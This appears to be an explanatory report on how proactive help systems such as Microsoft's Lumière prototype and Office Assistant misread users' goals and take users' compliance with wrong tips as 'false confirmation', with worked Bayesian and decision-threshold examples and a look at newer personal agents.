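# How users follow wrong guesses from software help systems, and how this confirms the guess

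## Help systems that guess what the user wants

A help system gives people instructions or advice on using software. Reactive help answers a request, which the user makes by typing a question or opening a manual page. Proactive help comes without a request, so the system first has to work out what the user is trying to do, a step called goal inference. It can use only the user's actions and words and the state of the document.

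Help systems often guess the user's goal wrong, and users often try the resulting advice anyway. If the system treats the user's next actions as new evidence about the goal, following the advice can seem to confirm the guess. The system then gives more advice of the same kind, and the user ends up working on a problem they didn't have. Microsoft researchers described this pattern after watching people use the Excel spreadsheet program in the 1990s. It is less clear how far it extends to later tools that finish sentences, write code or carry out tasks.

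### Inferring a goal from actions

People in difficulty with a program are often in no position to ask for help, and this is the main argument for offering it unasked. Finin, in *Providing Help and Advice in Task Oriented Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s, describes a newcomer to the UNIX operating system who wants to see a file on the screen. The newcomer tries "print", "type", "list", "display" and "show", none of which works, and then hunts for the help command under ten more names. (The thing to type was "man cat".) Other users do not know that they have anything to ask. Virvou (1999), in *Automatic reasoning and help about human errors in using an operating system*, recounts the case of a UNIX user who misspelled a file name in a copy command. The command was valid, so the computer created a second file with almost the same name and gave no warning. Virvou likens reactive help to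 an expert who comes when called and proactive help to an expert who watches over the user's shoulder. (The older literature says "passive" and "active" for the same pair.)

*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2003) reproduces a screen from Lumière, a Microsoft research prototype for Excel. In it, the user has searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused, and a window proposes help topics.

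Suppose the user wants to copy the sheet, a household budget, into another file. The menu searches, the selection and the pause all fit that goal, but they also fit changing the sheet's font or clearing it. Say that of every 100 users who behave like this, 60 want to change the formatting, 30 want to copy the sheet and 10 want to clear it (these numbers are invented). A program with exactly those frequencies in its model would do best to offer formatting advice, but it would be wrong for 40 of the 100 users, including this one. So even a well-built program can guess wrong when it makes the best guess the evidence allows.

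More evidence can shift the odds. For instance, a second open file would make copying more likely. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) lists several clues, including searching through menus, dwelling on an object, pausing after a burst of activity, and undoing a step or closing a dialog box soon after opening it. Most of these are better signs that the user is stuck than of what the user is stuck on. They are ambiguous even as signs of trouble, because a user may also pause for reasons unrelated to the task.

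Horvitz and colleagues also separate goals from needs. A goal is the task the user is focused on, and a need is the information or automated action that would help the user finish it faster or with less effort. Two people may both want to copy a sheet, while one needs the name of the command and the other needs no help. A proactive system can therefore be right about the goal and still offer useless help. This report is mainly concerned with wrong guesses about the goal.

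Older systems inferred goals by matching commands against a catalogue. Finin's experimental program, WIZARD, held a list of clumsy command sequences that beginners use, each tied to a single goal. If a user copied a file under a new name and then deleted the original, WIZARD inferred that the user wanted to rename it and recommended the rename command. Finin acknowledged, however, that one sequence can serve several goals, that different sequences can achieve the same goal, and that the commands may be scattered across a session. Virvou gives an example of scattered commands in which a user cuts some items, reads e-mail for a while and only then pastes them.

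Jameson points to a deeper obstacle. A user's goal is hard to recognise when their actions do not lead towards it, as is normal when someone is lost. The users who would gain most from a tip therefore often give the system the poorest evidence for choosing it, whereas someone who knows how to copy a sheet makes that goal clear but needs no help.

### Correct advice for the wrong task

If the budget keeper asks how to copy a sheet and the reply names a menu item that does not exist, they soon discover the error because they look for the item and cannot find it.

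A wrong guess about the user's goal is different because the instructions still work. Suppose a user wants to copy something, but the program gives accurate instructions for changing the font of every cell. The user follows them and the font changes, so no step exposes the mistake. An editor checking the tip for accuracy would miss it too. The user has to notice that the result is no closer to what they wanted, and a beginner may reasonably wonder whether formatting is a step that comes before copying.

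Help systems that answer questions also have to guess what the user wants, though less than systems that offer help unasked. The UNIX Consultant, a purely reactive system described by Virvou, had to infer what its users meant by their questions. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for household and industrial robots, grades assistance by how much information the robot lacks about the person. A reactive robot has information about the person's goal and way of working. In proactive collaboration, it has only the goal. In unprompted assistance, it has neither and must infer the person's needs from past interactions. A typed question supplies at least part of the goal, which moves a help system towards the reactive end of that scale.

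A wrong guess can also be nearly harmless. *ProAgent* (2025), a study of assistants that use sensors, reports that some of the comparison systems offered help with subway advertisements to people who were busy with their phones. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a hidden operator played the assistant. When one participant muttered "whatever that means" while reading, the operator asked whether an explanation would help, and the participant declined. These people could dismiss the offer because they were in the middle of something they understood, while a user who is lost has much less to compare the offer with.

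### Trust, reliance and a reasonable try

Users can follow a bad tip without trusting the help system too much, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes reliance as something an observer can record, such as accepting or rejecting advice. A person may think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or explore what the system can do. Someone who opens a menu because a tip mentioned it may just be curious.

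Over-reliance is following advice more than its accuracy warrants. Raees and Papangelis use a common and simpler test, which counts every acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance, even when accepting it was sensible. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice was correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was a sound policy.

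Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the second idea precisely in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgement. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. For example, if an AI is right 80 times in 100, a person alone is right 60 times, and the person can't tell the good advice from the bad, the best policy is to always follow the AI, even though this means accepting 20 wrong recommendations. The outcome test would count those 20 cases as over-reliance, but the definition of Guo and colleagues would not.

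Their framework assumes that the person already has their own answer. A stuck user often has none, and the alternative to trying the tip is more searching. Suppose the budget keeper would need ten minutes to find the copy command alone, trying a tip takes two minutes, and the tip has one chance in three of being right. Trying the tip first takes two minutes if it works and twelve if it fails, an average of about eight minutes and forty seconds. The user should try it, even though it will fail two times out of three. With these figures, trying the tip first saves time on average whenever it has more than one chance in five of being right.

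So following bad advice does not by itself prove excessive trust. This calculation assumes that the user sees within two minutes that the tip has failed. If the trial lasts more than about three minutes and twenty seconds, the user would have done better, on average, to ignore the tip. Users tend to spend longer on correct advice for the wrong task, because its steps keep working. To show over-reliance, a study needs to report whether users followed the advice, how long they persisted, and what they could have known.

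Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking, is one explanation for cases where users rely on help too much. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, someone may overlook a wrong total in a spreadsheet because no warning appeared beside the cell. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as errors of commission. Most of the evidence on misguided help also concerns these errors, but omission may play a part too, since a user absorbed in formatting tips has had no warning about the formula that is actually broken.

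### Interruption and distraction

Unrequested help can waste users' time by interrupting them or by distracting them, though everyday speech often blurs the two. An interruption breaks the user's attention and ends once the user has dismissed the message and resumed the task. A distraction shifts the user's time and attention from their own goal to the one the advice suggests. It can last many minutes and may feel like progress to the user.

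Jameson uses the word "distracting" for the way Microsoft's Office Assistant popped up on the screen, which in these terms is interruption. Horvitz and colleagues use the same word for advice that pushed the user down a path, which is distraction in the sense used here. The hidden operator's question to the muttering reader interrupted without distracting. Help can also distract with little interruption. WIZARD showed its comments in a separate window that users could resize, close or ignore, which kept interruption low but did nothing to make the comments relevant.

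Designers can face a trade-off between wrong guesses and interruptions. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes an assistant whose guidance can go wrong when the wearer acts outside the camera's view. Frequent requests for confirmation would catch these errors but would interrupt the task.

### From volunteered tips to personal agents

Researchers built many knowledgeable helpers in the 1980s, especially for UNIX. By Jameson's account, such work became less frequent in the 1990s, perhaps because researchers had come to see how hard the problem was. The best-known example, the Office Assistant, nevertheless dates from 1997. Language models later made unrequested suggestions an ordinary part of writing and programming. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) classifies both unrequested completions and programming tools that monitor the workspace and propose edits as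 proactive systems. Personal agents, the newest such systems, can carry out a task as well as recommend it. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). In December OpenAI extended its own agents, called dots, to a cheaper subscription, which Forlini (2026) presents as part of its competition with Meta in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has recently bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

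The reasoning behind these products has changed little since WIZARD. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that most people do not know how to use AI systems well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees proactive AI as the next big phase*. Finin's newcomer, who typed one wrong command after another, had the same trouble. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, writing as an OpenAI executive, expects the real breakthrough to come from assistants that understand a user's goals and do not wait for a prompt. With an agent, a user may only have to tap "approve" to comply with a wrong guess.

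### The four links of the loop

The pattern in the Excel study is a chain of four events, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The guess is wrong.** The assistant settles on formatting when the user wants to copy the sheet. To establish this, a researcher has to have the user's real goal from some other source, such as a task set in advance.
2. **The user acts on it.** The budget keeper opens the formatting menu and begins to experiment. Only a comparison with users who saw no tip, or a different one, can show that the tip was the cause.
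3. **The assistant reads the action as confirmation.** Opening the formatting menu is just what a user who wanted formatting would do. An assistant that leaves its own tip out of account becomes more certain of its mistake. This is false confirmation, and the evidence for it lies in the assistant's estimates or in the advice that it gives next.
4. **Time is lost.** Lost users also wander without any help, so the measure is the extra time compared with working unaided.

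A reader who follows a misleading paragraph in a printed manual can waste an afternoon, but the mistake does not affect the manual's later advice, because a manual does not respond to its reader. When a help system treats the user's compliance as confirmation of a wrong guess, one mistake becomes a confirmatory feedback loop. Each time the user follows the advice, the system gives more of the same kind.

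The third link can also operate over a longer period if a system adapts to a user by learning from the suggestions they accepted. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* warns designers against treating "every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit". An acceptance rate, for example, would count the budget keeper's visit to the formatting menu as a success. The paper recommends studying whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while continuing their task.

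## The 1990s Excel study in which experts posed as the help system

The evidence that these four events can follow one another comes from a Wizard of Oz study, an experiment in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Microsoft researchers ran it early in the Lumière project, before they built their models of Excel users. Horvitz and colleagues describe the study in one section of their 1998 paper and give the loop only a few sentences. They don't date the sessions, but the first ones probably took place in 1993, since the project began that year and had a prototype by the end of it.

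### How the study worked

The researchers wanted to know how well a person could guess a user's goal just by watching the screen. They reasoned that whatever experts found difficult would also be difficult to automate. They also hoped to learn which clues experts used to judge whether a user needed help, and what kind.

The researchers gave spreadsheet tasks to subjects with varying skill in Excel. They told the subjects that an experimental help system would follow their activity and occasionally guess how best to help. The advice appeared on a second monitor next to the subject's own, but it was typed by an expert in another room who could see the subject's display, mouse movements and typing. Nobody told the experts what the tasks were. The subjects and experts had to think aloud, and the researchers filmed both groups and the subjects' screens.

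The experts knew Excel well but had little more information about the subject than a program would. Their room was acoustically isolated, so if a subject said "I don't see what this has to do with my chart", the tape recorded the remark but the expert didn't hear it. The paper mentions no way for subjects to reply to the advice. An expert had to judge whether a tip had helped by watching what the subject did next.

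The researchers could see more than either the users or the experts, because they had chosen the tasks and had recordings of both groups thinking aloud. In *Lumiere Project*, a later account on his website, Horvitz writes that the team used protocol analysis, which here meant studying the videotapes and the transcripts of what people said as they worked.

Neither account follows a session from start to finish, but *Intelligent user assistance facility*, a patent filed in 1996 by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, illustrates what an observer might see. It describes a hypothetical user who has to update a bar chart and has never changed one before. The user double-clicks on the chart, then stops to think or look for the next step. An observer could take this as a sign of trouble with charts, but the user might behave the same way whether they wanted to add a month's figures or change the colour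 of the bars.

### What the experts and the subjects did

The experts could identify goals by watching, but they found it hard. They were typically unsure what the subject was trying to do and which kind of help would be worth giving. Sometimes they recognised the goal with an "Aha!" after a period of confusion. Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown*, an insider's memoir of the Office team, describes a similar difficulty. Even the office "guru", the colleague everyone asks for help, finds it hard to judge when to step in while looking over someone's shoulder.

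The subjects generally read the advice carefully and often took it seriously, although the researchers had told them that the system was experimental. When the advice was wrong, they still often got distracted and began to experiment with the features it described. The advice appeared on a separate monitor, so they could have ignored it.

The experts saw the subjects trying out the features and concluded that they had recognised the subjects' goal. This encouraged the experts to keep giving advice that pushed the subjects further in the same direction. Horvitz and colleagues call this "false confirmation" and write that it could lead to work on the wrong problem and a loss of efficiency.

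They give no example, but the bar chart task might have gone as follows. The subject wants to add June's sales. The expert sees the double-click and the pause, guesses that the subject wants different colours, and types instructions for changing them. The subject has no better idea, so they open the colour settings and try a few. To the expert in the other room, the subject seems to have wanted new colours and found out how to get them, so the expert moves on to patterns and borders. All the instructions work, but the subject still hasn't added June's sales.

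### The habits the experts learned

Over time, the experts got better at dealing with this. They became more conservative about offering advice, phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), and divided it into small steps that were easy to understand.

Horvitz and colleagues do not explain why these habits helped, but there are plausible reasons. An expert who waits for more evidence will send fewer wrong tips. Conditional wording shows the subject what the expert has guessed, so someone trying to add June's sales can reject a tip that begins "if you are trying to change the colours" without opening a menu. Small steps limit how far the subject goes before noticing that something is wrong. But they could also make matters worse, because an expert who counts each completed step as a success will receive more false confirmation from five small steps than from one long instruction.

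The researchers did not test any of the habits separately, and the experts may have improved for other reasons. For instance, an expert who watched several subjects do the same tasks would soon have worked out what the tasks were. The researchers do not report whether this happened. Still, the first habit resembles advice that Horvitz, the study's lead author, gave designers a year later. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, lists "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the key problems with automated assistants, and recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the goal is uncertain.

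### What the study can establish

The 1998 paper does not give the number of subjects, experts or sessions. It also does not report how often the advice was wrong, how many wrong tips led to a loop, or how much time the subjects lost. There was apparently no comparison group working without advice. The later account on Horvitz's website mentions "a number of" Wizard of Oz studies, but gives no figures for them and omits the loop. Leah Kaufman, who managed the sessions, is named only in the paper's acknowledgements.

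These gaps matter more for some steps in the process than for others. The researchers had set the tasks, so they could tell when an expert had guessed wrong. The experts also said what they thought as they watched, which gave the researchers good evidence of false confirmation, usually the hardest step to observe. A human helper's beliefs normally go unrecorded, unlike a program's estimates, which can be logged.

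The study had no comparison group, so it is harder to be sure that the advice caused the detours. The subjects' spoken thoughts could settle this in individual cases, for example if someone read a tip and said "let's try that". The paper quotes no such remarks, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement of the tapes.

The evidence for lost time is the weakest, because even spoken thoughts cannot show how long a subject would have taken without help. Horvitz and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they write that subjects would "often" become distracted, but only that the whole pattern "could" reduce efficiency.

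The study probably shows that a loop can happen, since a few well-observed cases are enough for that. A few cases are not enough to establish how common loops are or how much time they take. The published description is compatible with five loops of two minutes each, in which the subjects would have lost ten minutes in total, and with twenty loops of fifteen minutes each, in which they would have lost five hours.

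The laboratory may also have affected how people behaved. The subjects worked on camera, on tasks someone else had chosen, and knew the researchers were interested in the help system. They may have given its advice more attention than they would have at their own desks with a deadline. On the other hand, the warning that the system was experimental should have made them more sceptical. The advice also came from a person who could read the screen and write a sensible sentence, so it may have been more convincing than anything a program of the time could produce. Even an exact count of how often subjects followed the experts would therefore not measure how often users follow software.

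One reason to believe the finding is that it was inconvenient for the people who reported it. They were building a system to give unrequested help, and they found that such help could do harm even when an expert wrote it.

### Why an expert could be misled

In the study, users' compliance misled human experts, so crude software can't be the only cause of this kind of mistake. The experts had written the advice themselves, so they had the information they needed to realise that a subject might simply be following it.

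An action is evidence for a guess about a user's goal only to the extent that users with other goals would be less likely to take it. Before the expert gives any advice, visiting the colour settings is a fairly good sign that the subject wants to change the colours, because someone adding June's sales would rarely go there. Once the expert has recommended the colour settings, the same visit is much weaker evidence, because many people with other goals will go there too. The experts seem not to have allowed for this, at least at first.

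The experts may have been too busy, since they had to watch the screen, talk through their reasoning and compose advice all at once. They may also have wanted to believe they were right, since the researchers had asked them to guess the subjects' goals, and a guess looked right when a subject followed the tip based on it.

Better guessing would reduce the number of wrong tips but not remove the problem, because a subject can follow a skilled helper's wrong tip just as readily. A program can avoid the experts' mistake, since it doesn't get flustered, if its designers think to have it record each tip and give less weight to the actions that come after it. The sessions gave the Lumière team six classes of clue to build into its software, including the searches, pauses and reversals described earlier, roundabout sequences of commands, and the content of the document. None of the six covers whether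 the user has just read a piece of advice.

### Behavioural confirmation between people

Social psychologists had already described a similar pattern between people, which they call behavioural confirmation. Someone acts on a mistaken belief about another person, and this leads the other person to behave in a way that seems to confirm the belief.

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, tested this with 108 male students in groups of three. One student in each group received a randomly assigned fake questionnaire that made his opponent look either hostile or gentle. The two then competed in a test of reaction times, taking turns to control a "noise weapon" with six levels of loudness. Among students who expected a hostile opponent, 61% chose levels that averaged in the top half of the scale, compared with 28% of those who expected a gentle one. The opponents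 knew nothing about the questionnaires, yet those labeled hostile later used the weapon more aggressively themselves.

The tip in the Excel study had the same role as the loud noise in Snyder and Swann's experiment. The expert acted on a belief about the subject, the subject responded, and the expert took the response as independent evidence for the belief. Unlike the Excel study, Snyder and Swann's experiment had a comparison between groups with randomly assigned labels, so they could attribute the difference between the two groups of opponents to what the first students believed.

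Snyder and Swann also doubted that earlier studies of teachers and experimenters had shown quite the same process. Teachers who expect certain results from their pupils may feel that their own competence is being judged, and so have a personal stake in seeing the expectation come true. The Excel experts arguably had the same kind of stake in their guesses, which is a reason for caution in applying their case to a program that has none.

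People can also confirm a belief without changing anyone's behaviour. *Interpreting interpersonal behavior* (1986), a review in *Science*, points out that people tend to find what they expect partly because they process information selectively. An Excel expert might have done this by noticing the clicks that fitted the guess and overlooking the rest. Darley and Gross (1983) had written that people often test their beliefs about others in a biased way that leads to "false confirmation", the phrase that Horvitz and colleagues later used for the experts' mistake. The Excel paper does not separate selective attention by the experts from changes in the users' behaviour, and both may have occurred. A design that stops users from following bad tips would not stop a helper from misreading what they do.

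The Excel study leaves open whether a wrong guess still influences users after the tips stop. In a later stage of the noise experiment, each opponent played a third student, who knew nothing about him. Opponents who had been labelled hostile stayed more hostile if the researchers had encouraged them to see their behaviour as a reflection of their own personality, but not if they had been encouraged to see it as a reaction to the first student. Something similar might happen with advice. A subject who thinks "I'm only trying this because the system suggested it" could easily drop the colour settings, while one who has come to believe that the chart needs new colours may keep changing them after the tips stop.

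Psychologists disagree about how strong these effects are in ordinary life. Some argue that most expectations about other people come true because they were already accurate. Many of the Excel experts' guesses were presumably right too, and subjects would have followed those tips as well. This is partly why compliance is so persuasive, since a user trying a bad tip can look just like a user who has received a good one.

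## How a followed suggestion misleads the program: Lumière/Excel and the Office Assistant

After the Wizard of Oz study, the Lumière team built Lumière/Excel, a prototype that used probabilities to do the experts' job. False confirmation is easier to measure in this program than in an expert, whose confidence rises by an unknown amount when a user follows a tip. One can calculate how far the program's estimate rises and how far it should have risen.

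### From clicks to probabilities

The ordinary version of Excel kept no usable record of what people were doing, so Horvitz and colleagues worked with its developers on a special version that recorded which menus the user visited, which dialog boxes opened and closed, and which cells or charts the user selected. Because a single click means little, they also wrote a small language for describing patterns of activity, such as events in a certain order, the number of times something happened within a set period, or several seconds in which the user did nothing. They combined these patterns into larger events with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The program could also adjust its time limits to the rate at which each user gave commands, since people work at different speeds.

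These events fed a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The network covered about 40 problems that an Excel user might have. Such a network needs a starting probability for each problem and an estimate of how likely each event would be if the user had that problem. Bayes' rule then turns the events into new probabilities. For a single guess that is either right or wrong, the rule is:

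odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the guess is right, divided by its probability if the guess is wrong. An event that is twice as likely when the guess is right doubles the odds that the guess is right, while an event that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

The program also calculated a separate probability that the user would like help at that moment.

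A menu search from ten minutes ago is poor evidence of what someone wants now, so the program gave evidence less weight as it aged. For certain events, experts set how long the event kept its full weight and how quickly that weight then decayed. They sometimes expressed the rate of decay as a "likelihood half-life", counted in user actions. With a half-life of ten actions, the probabilities attached to an event would move halfway back to their "not seen" values after ten further actions, and three-quarters of the way after twenty.

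Decay helps a program keep up when the user moves to a new task. But once the program starts giving advice, the first actions to fade are those that came before a tip, which are the only ones the tip can't have influenced. Whatever the user did after reading the tip is recent and still has its full weight.

### A worked example of false confirmation

The numbers in this example are invented. A user searches through several menus and pauses, and the program estimates a 0.4 probability that they want a chart. It shows a tip about charts, and the user opens the chart menu.

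Suppose that, without advice, 60% of users who want a chart would open the chart menu at this point, as would 5% of users who want something else. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12. The program's odds that the user wants a chart start at 2 to 3 and rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. The program gives a second chart tip, the user follows it, and the odds rise to 96 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

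But this user had read the tip. Suppose that 80% of users who want a chart open the menu after reading it, and so do 40% of those who want something else, because they are stuck and think the tip is worth a try. The ratio is then only 2. The first visit to the menu raises the probability that the user wants a chart to 0.57, and the second action raises it to 0.73.

| Likelihoods the program uses | Before the tip | After one followed tip | After two |
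|---|---|---|---|
| Those of unadvised users (0.6 and 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Those of advised users (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Everyone follows every tip (1 and 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Of 100 users in this position, 40 want a chart, and 32 of them open the chart menu after the tip. The other 60 want something else, but 24 of them open it too, so only 57% of the 56 people in the menu want a chart. After the second tip, about 35 users are still following the tips, and about 10 of them never wanted a chart. A program that used the first row of the table would assign a 99% probability to each of the 35 wanting one.

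The second row probably still overstates the evidence, because it counts the second action as independent of the first. Someone who has followed one tip may be more inclined to follow the next, whatever their goal. The last row shows the extreme case, in which everyone follows every tip, so following one is no evidence of what the user wants.

Actions such as undoing a step or closing a dialog box as soon as it opens remain informative because the tip didn't suggest them. Suppose that 10% of the advised users who want a chart close the chart dialog at once, compared with 50% of those who don't. If our user does this after the first tip, the correct estimate falls from 0.57 to 0.21. Even the overconfident program's estimate would fall from 0.89 to 0.62. Ignoring a tip is also evidence. In the example above, 20% of the users who want a chart ignore the first tip, compared with 60% of the others,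 so the estimate should fall from 0.4 to 0.18 if our user ignores it.

A program can still misuse these signals. Lumière treated undoing a step and quickly closing a dialog as clues that the user was in trouble, which they often are. But if a program raises its estimate that the user needs help without lowering its estimate that the help should be about charts, it will respond to a rejected chart dialog with more advice on charts.

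Lumière/Excel was probably open to false confirmation. In the model that Horvitz and colleagues describe, earlier help affects the user's competence, and the user's needs affect the user's actions, but they mention no link from the tip on the screen to the action that follows it. Without that link, a program has to treat a visit to the chart menu the same way whether or not it has just recommended one. The researchers report no test of this, so the size of the error in practice is unknown.

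The prototype could also carry a mistake into later sessions. It kept a lasting profile of the key tasks each user had completed and the help topics they had read, and it could use this to adjust its later estimates. A user who had completed a chart only because of a wrong tip might therefore start the next session with a record of experience in charts.

### How the prototype limited its offers

Lumière/Excel offered unrequested help only when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold, which the user could change. Each offer came with a slider, which Horvitz says on his website ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The offer appeared in a small window that didn't take keyboard input away from the spreadsheet, so the user could keep typing. If the user neither clicked on the window nor moved the mouse over it, its title changed to "Sorry for the Bother..." and the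 window disappeared. The program kept a record of what it had recommended and made no further offer until its list of most likely topics changed.

These defences work well against interruption but less well against distraction, because the timeout and the rule against repeats mainly protect a user who ignores the tip. Someone who is following a tip has already interacted with the window, so it doesn't time out. As they explore the chart menus, the most likely topic may shift from creating a chart to formatting one, which counts as a change, so the program can make another offer.

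Another weakness of the slider is that it set a threshold only for the probability that the user needed help, not for the probability that the program had chosen the right topic. Suppose the program estimates a 90% chance that someone is stuck and, if they are, a 40% chance that the trouble is with charts. A chart tip then has a 36% chance of being what they need, but it would appear even with the threshold set at 80%.

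### When a tip is worth offering

The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing drawbacks against benefits. Horvitz published the method in 1999, illustrating it with LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming e-mail and offered to schedule meetings.

The method starts from four outcomes. The user either has the goal that the program has guessed or doesn't, and the program either acts or stays silent. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the guess is right, then:

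expected utility of acting = p × u(act, right) + (1 − p) × u(act, wrong)

expected utility of silence = p × u(silent, right) + (1 − p) × u(silent, wrong)

The program should act when the first figure is higher. Horvitz finds the break-even probability, which he calls p*, by setting the two equal. Write G for the gain from acting when the guess is right, u(act, right) − u(silent, right), and L for the loss from acting when it is wrong, u(silent, wrong) − u(act, wrong). The equation reduces to p × G = (1 − p) × L, and therefore:

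p* = L / (L + G)

This is the advice threshold. As an invented example, suppose a correct tip saves the user 60 seconds, after subtracting reading time, and a wrong tip wastes 20 seconds of reading. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 60), or 0.25. The chart tip, with its probability of 0.4, would be worth offering because it would save an average of 12 seconds per user.

Now suppose that 40% of the users who get a wrong tip follow it and lose 300 seconds on the wrong task. The expected loss from a wrong tip becomes 20 + 0.4 × 300, or 140 seconds, and the threshold rises to 140 / (140 + 60), or 0.70. At a probability of 0.4, the chart tip now leaves users a minute worse off on average. It stops being worthwhile once more than about 7% of the users who don't want a chart follow it. So if users are likely to follow wrong tips, the program should offer fewer tips.

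After the user has followed one tip, false confirmation raises the overconfident program's probability to 0.89, which is above even the higher threshold. If a second tip could save or waste as much time as the first, the program would calculate that it saves about 38 seconds on average. At the correct probability of 0.57, the tip would waste about 26 seconds on average.

A correct tip saves time only if the user acts on it, so compliance isn't bad in itself. The threshold rises because some users follow tips they have no use for. It would fall again if those users could recognise a wrong tip sooner or lost less time by following it.

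Horvitz points out that the threshold should be higher when the user is concentrating on another task, and lower when the screen has room for a window that covers nothing important or when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help. His examples of unwanted help involve interruptions that take up attention and screen space, but the time lost to a diversion belongs in the same term of the equation. Users may overlook this loss when they set a threshold for themselves. They know when a window has annoyed them, but they may think of five minutes spent on the wrong menu as part of the job.

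### What shipped in Office 97

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997, with an animated paperclip as the default character. The Office team had expanded the prototype's design to cover far more possible goals, up to thousands in each program, but with shallower models. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the assistant kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's competence. It tracked a small set of simple actions and considered only the most recent ones. It also used probabilities only when the user asked for help, not to decide when to offer help unprompted.

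When asked for help, the assistant could suggest topics based on the user's recent actions. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a blog post by a manager of the Office team, gives the example of a user who clicks Print, cancels and clicks Print again. If this user then clicked on the assistant, it should suggest help with printing. When users typed a question in their own words instead, the program ignored their recent actions.

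Because the program had no user profile and only a short memory, a mistake about the user could not last long. But a short memory has the same drawback as decay. If a tip sent someone into an unfamiliar dialog, and they got stuck there and clicked on the character for help, the few actions the program considered would mostly be ones the tip had caused. Horvitz and colleagues don't say whether this ever happened. Typing a question would have avoided the problem, because of what looks like a limitation of the design.

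### Where the pop-ups came from

The tips that people remember came from a different part of the software. Horvitz writes on his website that the Office team added "a relatively simple rule-based system" to make the character appear with tips. When his group heard about the plan, they worried that it would distract users. According to The Economist's *Son of paperclip* (2001), someone at Microsoft judged the original Bayesian timing too cautious, and the company replaced it with a cruder method so that the paperclip would appear more often.

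The best-known rule was simple. When a user opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the character offered help writing a letter. The Office memoir Hardcore Software calls this "really the mistake". The team had thought it acceptable because Word already showed a tip about letters in a yellow bar across the top of the screen.

The memoirist does not accept that more of the Bayesian method would have saved the feature. He found the method inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands and the program had too many decisions to make. He was also hurt when Horvitz blamed the Office team in the press, since he considered the assistant as much the researchers' work as theirs. Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), another insider's account, says that Horvitz's prototype helped motivate the assistant, although the Office group took its code from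 Microsoft Bob, a failed program for home users.

There is good evidence on the narrower question of where the tips came from. The 1998 paper, written by researchers still working closely with the Office team, states that the shipped product did not use probabilities to volunteer help. Whether Bayesian timing would have annoyed people less is harder to say, because none of these accounts describes a trial comparing the two methods.

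The Office team also used the character to deliver ordinary messages, such as asking whether to save a file or reporting that a spelling check had finished. Many of its appearances therefore had nothing to do with guessing the user's goals. Users who complained that the paperclip kept popping up may have been complaining partly about these ordinary messages.

### Why users disliked it

Someone who types "Dear" and a name at the top of a new page is very probably writing a letter. The famous tip was therefore a good guess about the user's goal, but most people who write letters don't want help with it. In The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, one Harvard student said he had "learned how to write letters in grade two". He could see at once that the offer was useless to him, so it interrupted him without misleading him. Users who clicked "Yes" may have fared worse. According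 to the memoir, they got an "incredibly complicated" series of options for their letter, most of which went unused.

The Crimson article reports on Luke Swartz's Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, for which he interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters. He named the offer to help write a letter as the assistant's main fault, and concluded that such characters should follow human etiquette and leave users feeling in control. He also found that people's reactions depended on how the character looked, what label it had and whether it told jokes. Some of these factors have little to do with the quality of the advice.

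The dislike was widespread but not universal. Fortune (2016) describes the paperclip as "almost universally reviled" and notes that Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001. Swartz, however, found users who thought it helpful or entertaining, and years later Microsoft was still getting letters from people who loved it. The character had also done well in early tests, according to the memoir, and the company put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97 as a whole. The character may have done better in tests because participants were meeting it for the first time, whereas an office worker might see the same offer with every letter.

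None of this shows that the Office Assistant led users to confirm its wrong guesses by following them. Swartz studied why people disliked the character, and interruption explains his findings better than distraction does. Dislike may even have protected people, because a user who dismisses every tip can't be misled by one.

### Assistants that learn from accepted suggestions

A program that keeps learning from its user can preserve a mistake for much longer than the Office Assistant could. Developers trained LookOut, an early example, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept collecting examples as its owner worked. If the owner used the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut saved that message as relevant. Horvitz mentions no exception for when LookOut itself had offered the calendar. A user who accepted a mistaken offer out of curiosity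 could therefore have given LookOut an example that favoured more such offers.

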